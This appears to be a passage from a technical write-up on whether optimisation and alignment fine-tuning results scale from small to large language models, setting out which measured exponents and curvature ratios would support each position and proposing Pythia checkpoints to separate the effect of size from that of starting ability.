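ε can stay the same as models grow if the sum of curvatures does. If the sum instead grows in proportion to *d*, ε has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ to keep the added term from growing, which makes the loss differences harder to resolve. A useful theorem would therefore bound both the sum and its ratio to the largest curvature over the whole distance that training covers.

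### Results that would favour each position

An exponent whose 95% range lies entirely above 0.25 would support the view that small-model results do not carry over, at least for the slowdown. The evidence would be strongest if the curvature ratio tr(*H*)/κ rose at the same rate, because poor tuning of the larger models could also increase the slowdown. If the slowdown rose while the curvature ratio stayed flat, rounding or unsuitable settings would be the more likely cause.

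If results carry over because few directions matter, the exponent should be close to 0. With four seeds per size, the experiment could estimate it to within about 0.06. The curvature ratio and the ratio of best learning rates should also stay flat, and the 72-billion-weight model should match the published prediction. A steady rise in the curvature ratio would count against this position even if the slowdown had not yet visibly changed, as in the example with the hidden bend.

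The claim that larger models are easier to tune requires an exponent clearly below 0. Larger models usually also start with better abilities, so to isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to compare models of different sizes that start at the same level. The Pythia family is suitable because its models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, were trained on the same data in the same order, and have public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. If a large model's early checkpoint were no easier to tune than a small model's final checkpoint with the same starting abilities, better pretraining would explain the larger models' advantage, rather than size alone.

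Even if the exponent is near 0, the judge might increasingly prefer the first-order model at equal loss as models grow. In that case, the optimisation result would carry over to larger models but the alignment result would not. A developer who wants better behaviour should give the judged comparison more weight.
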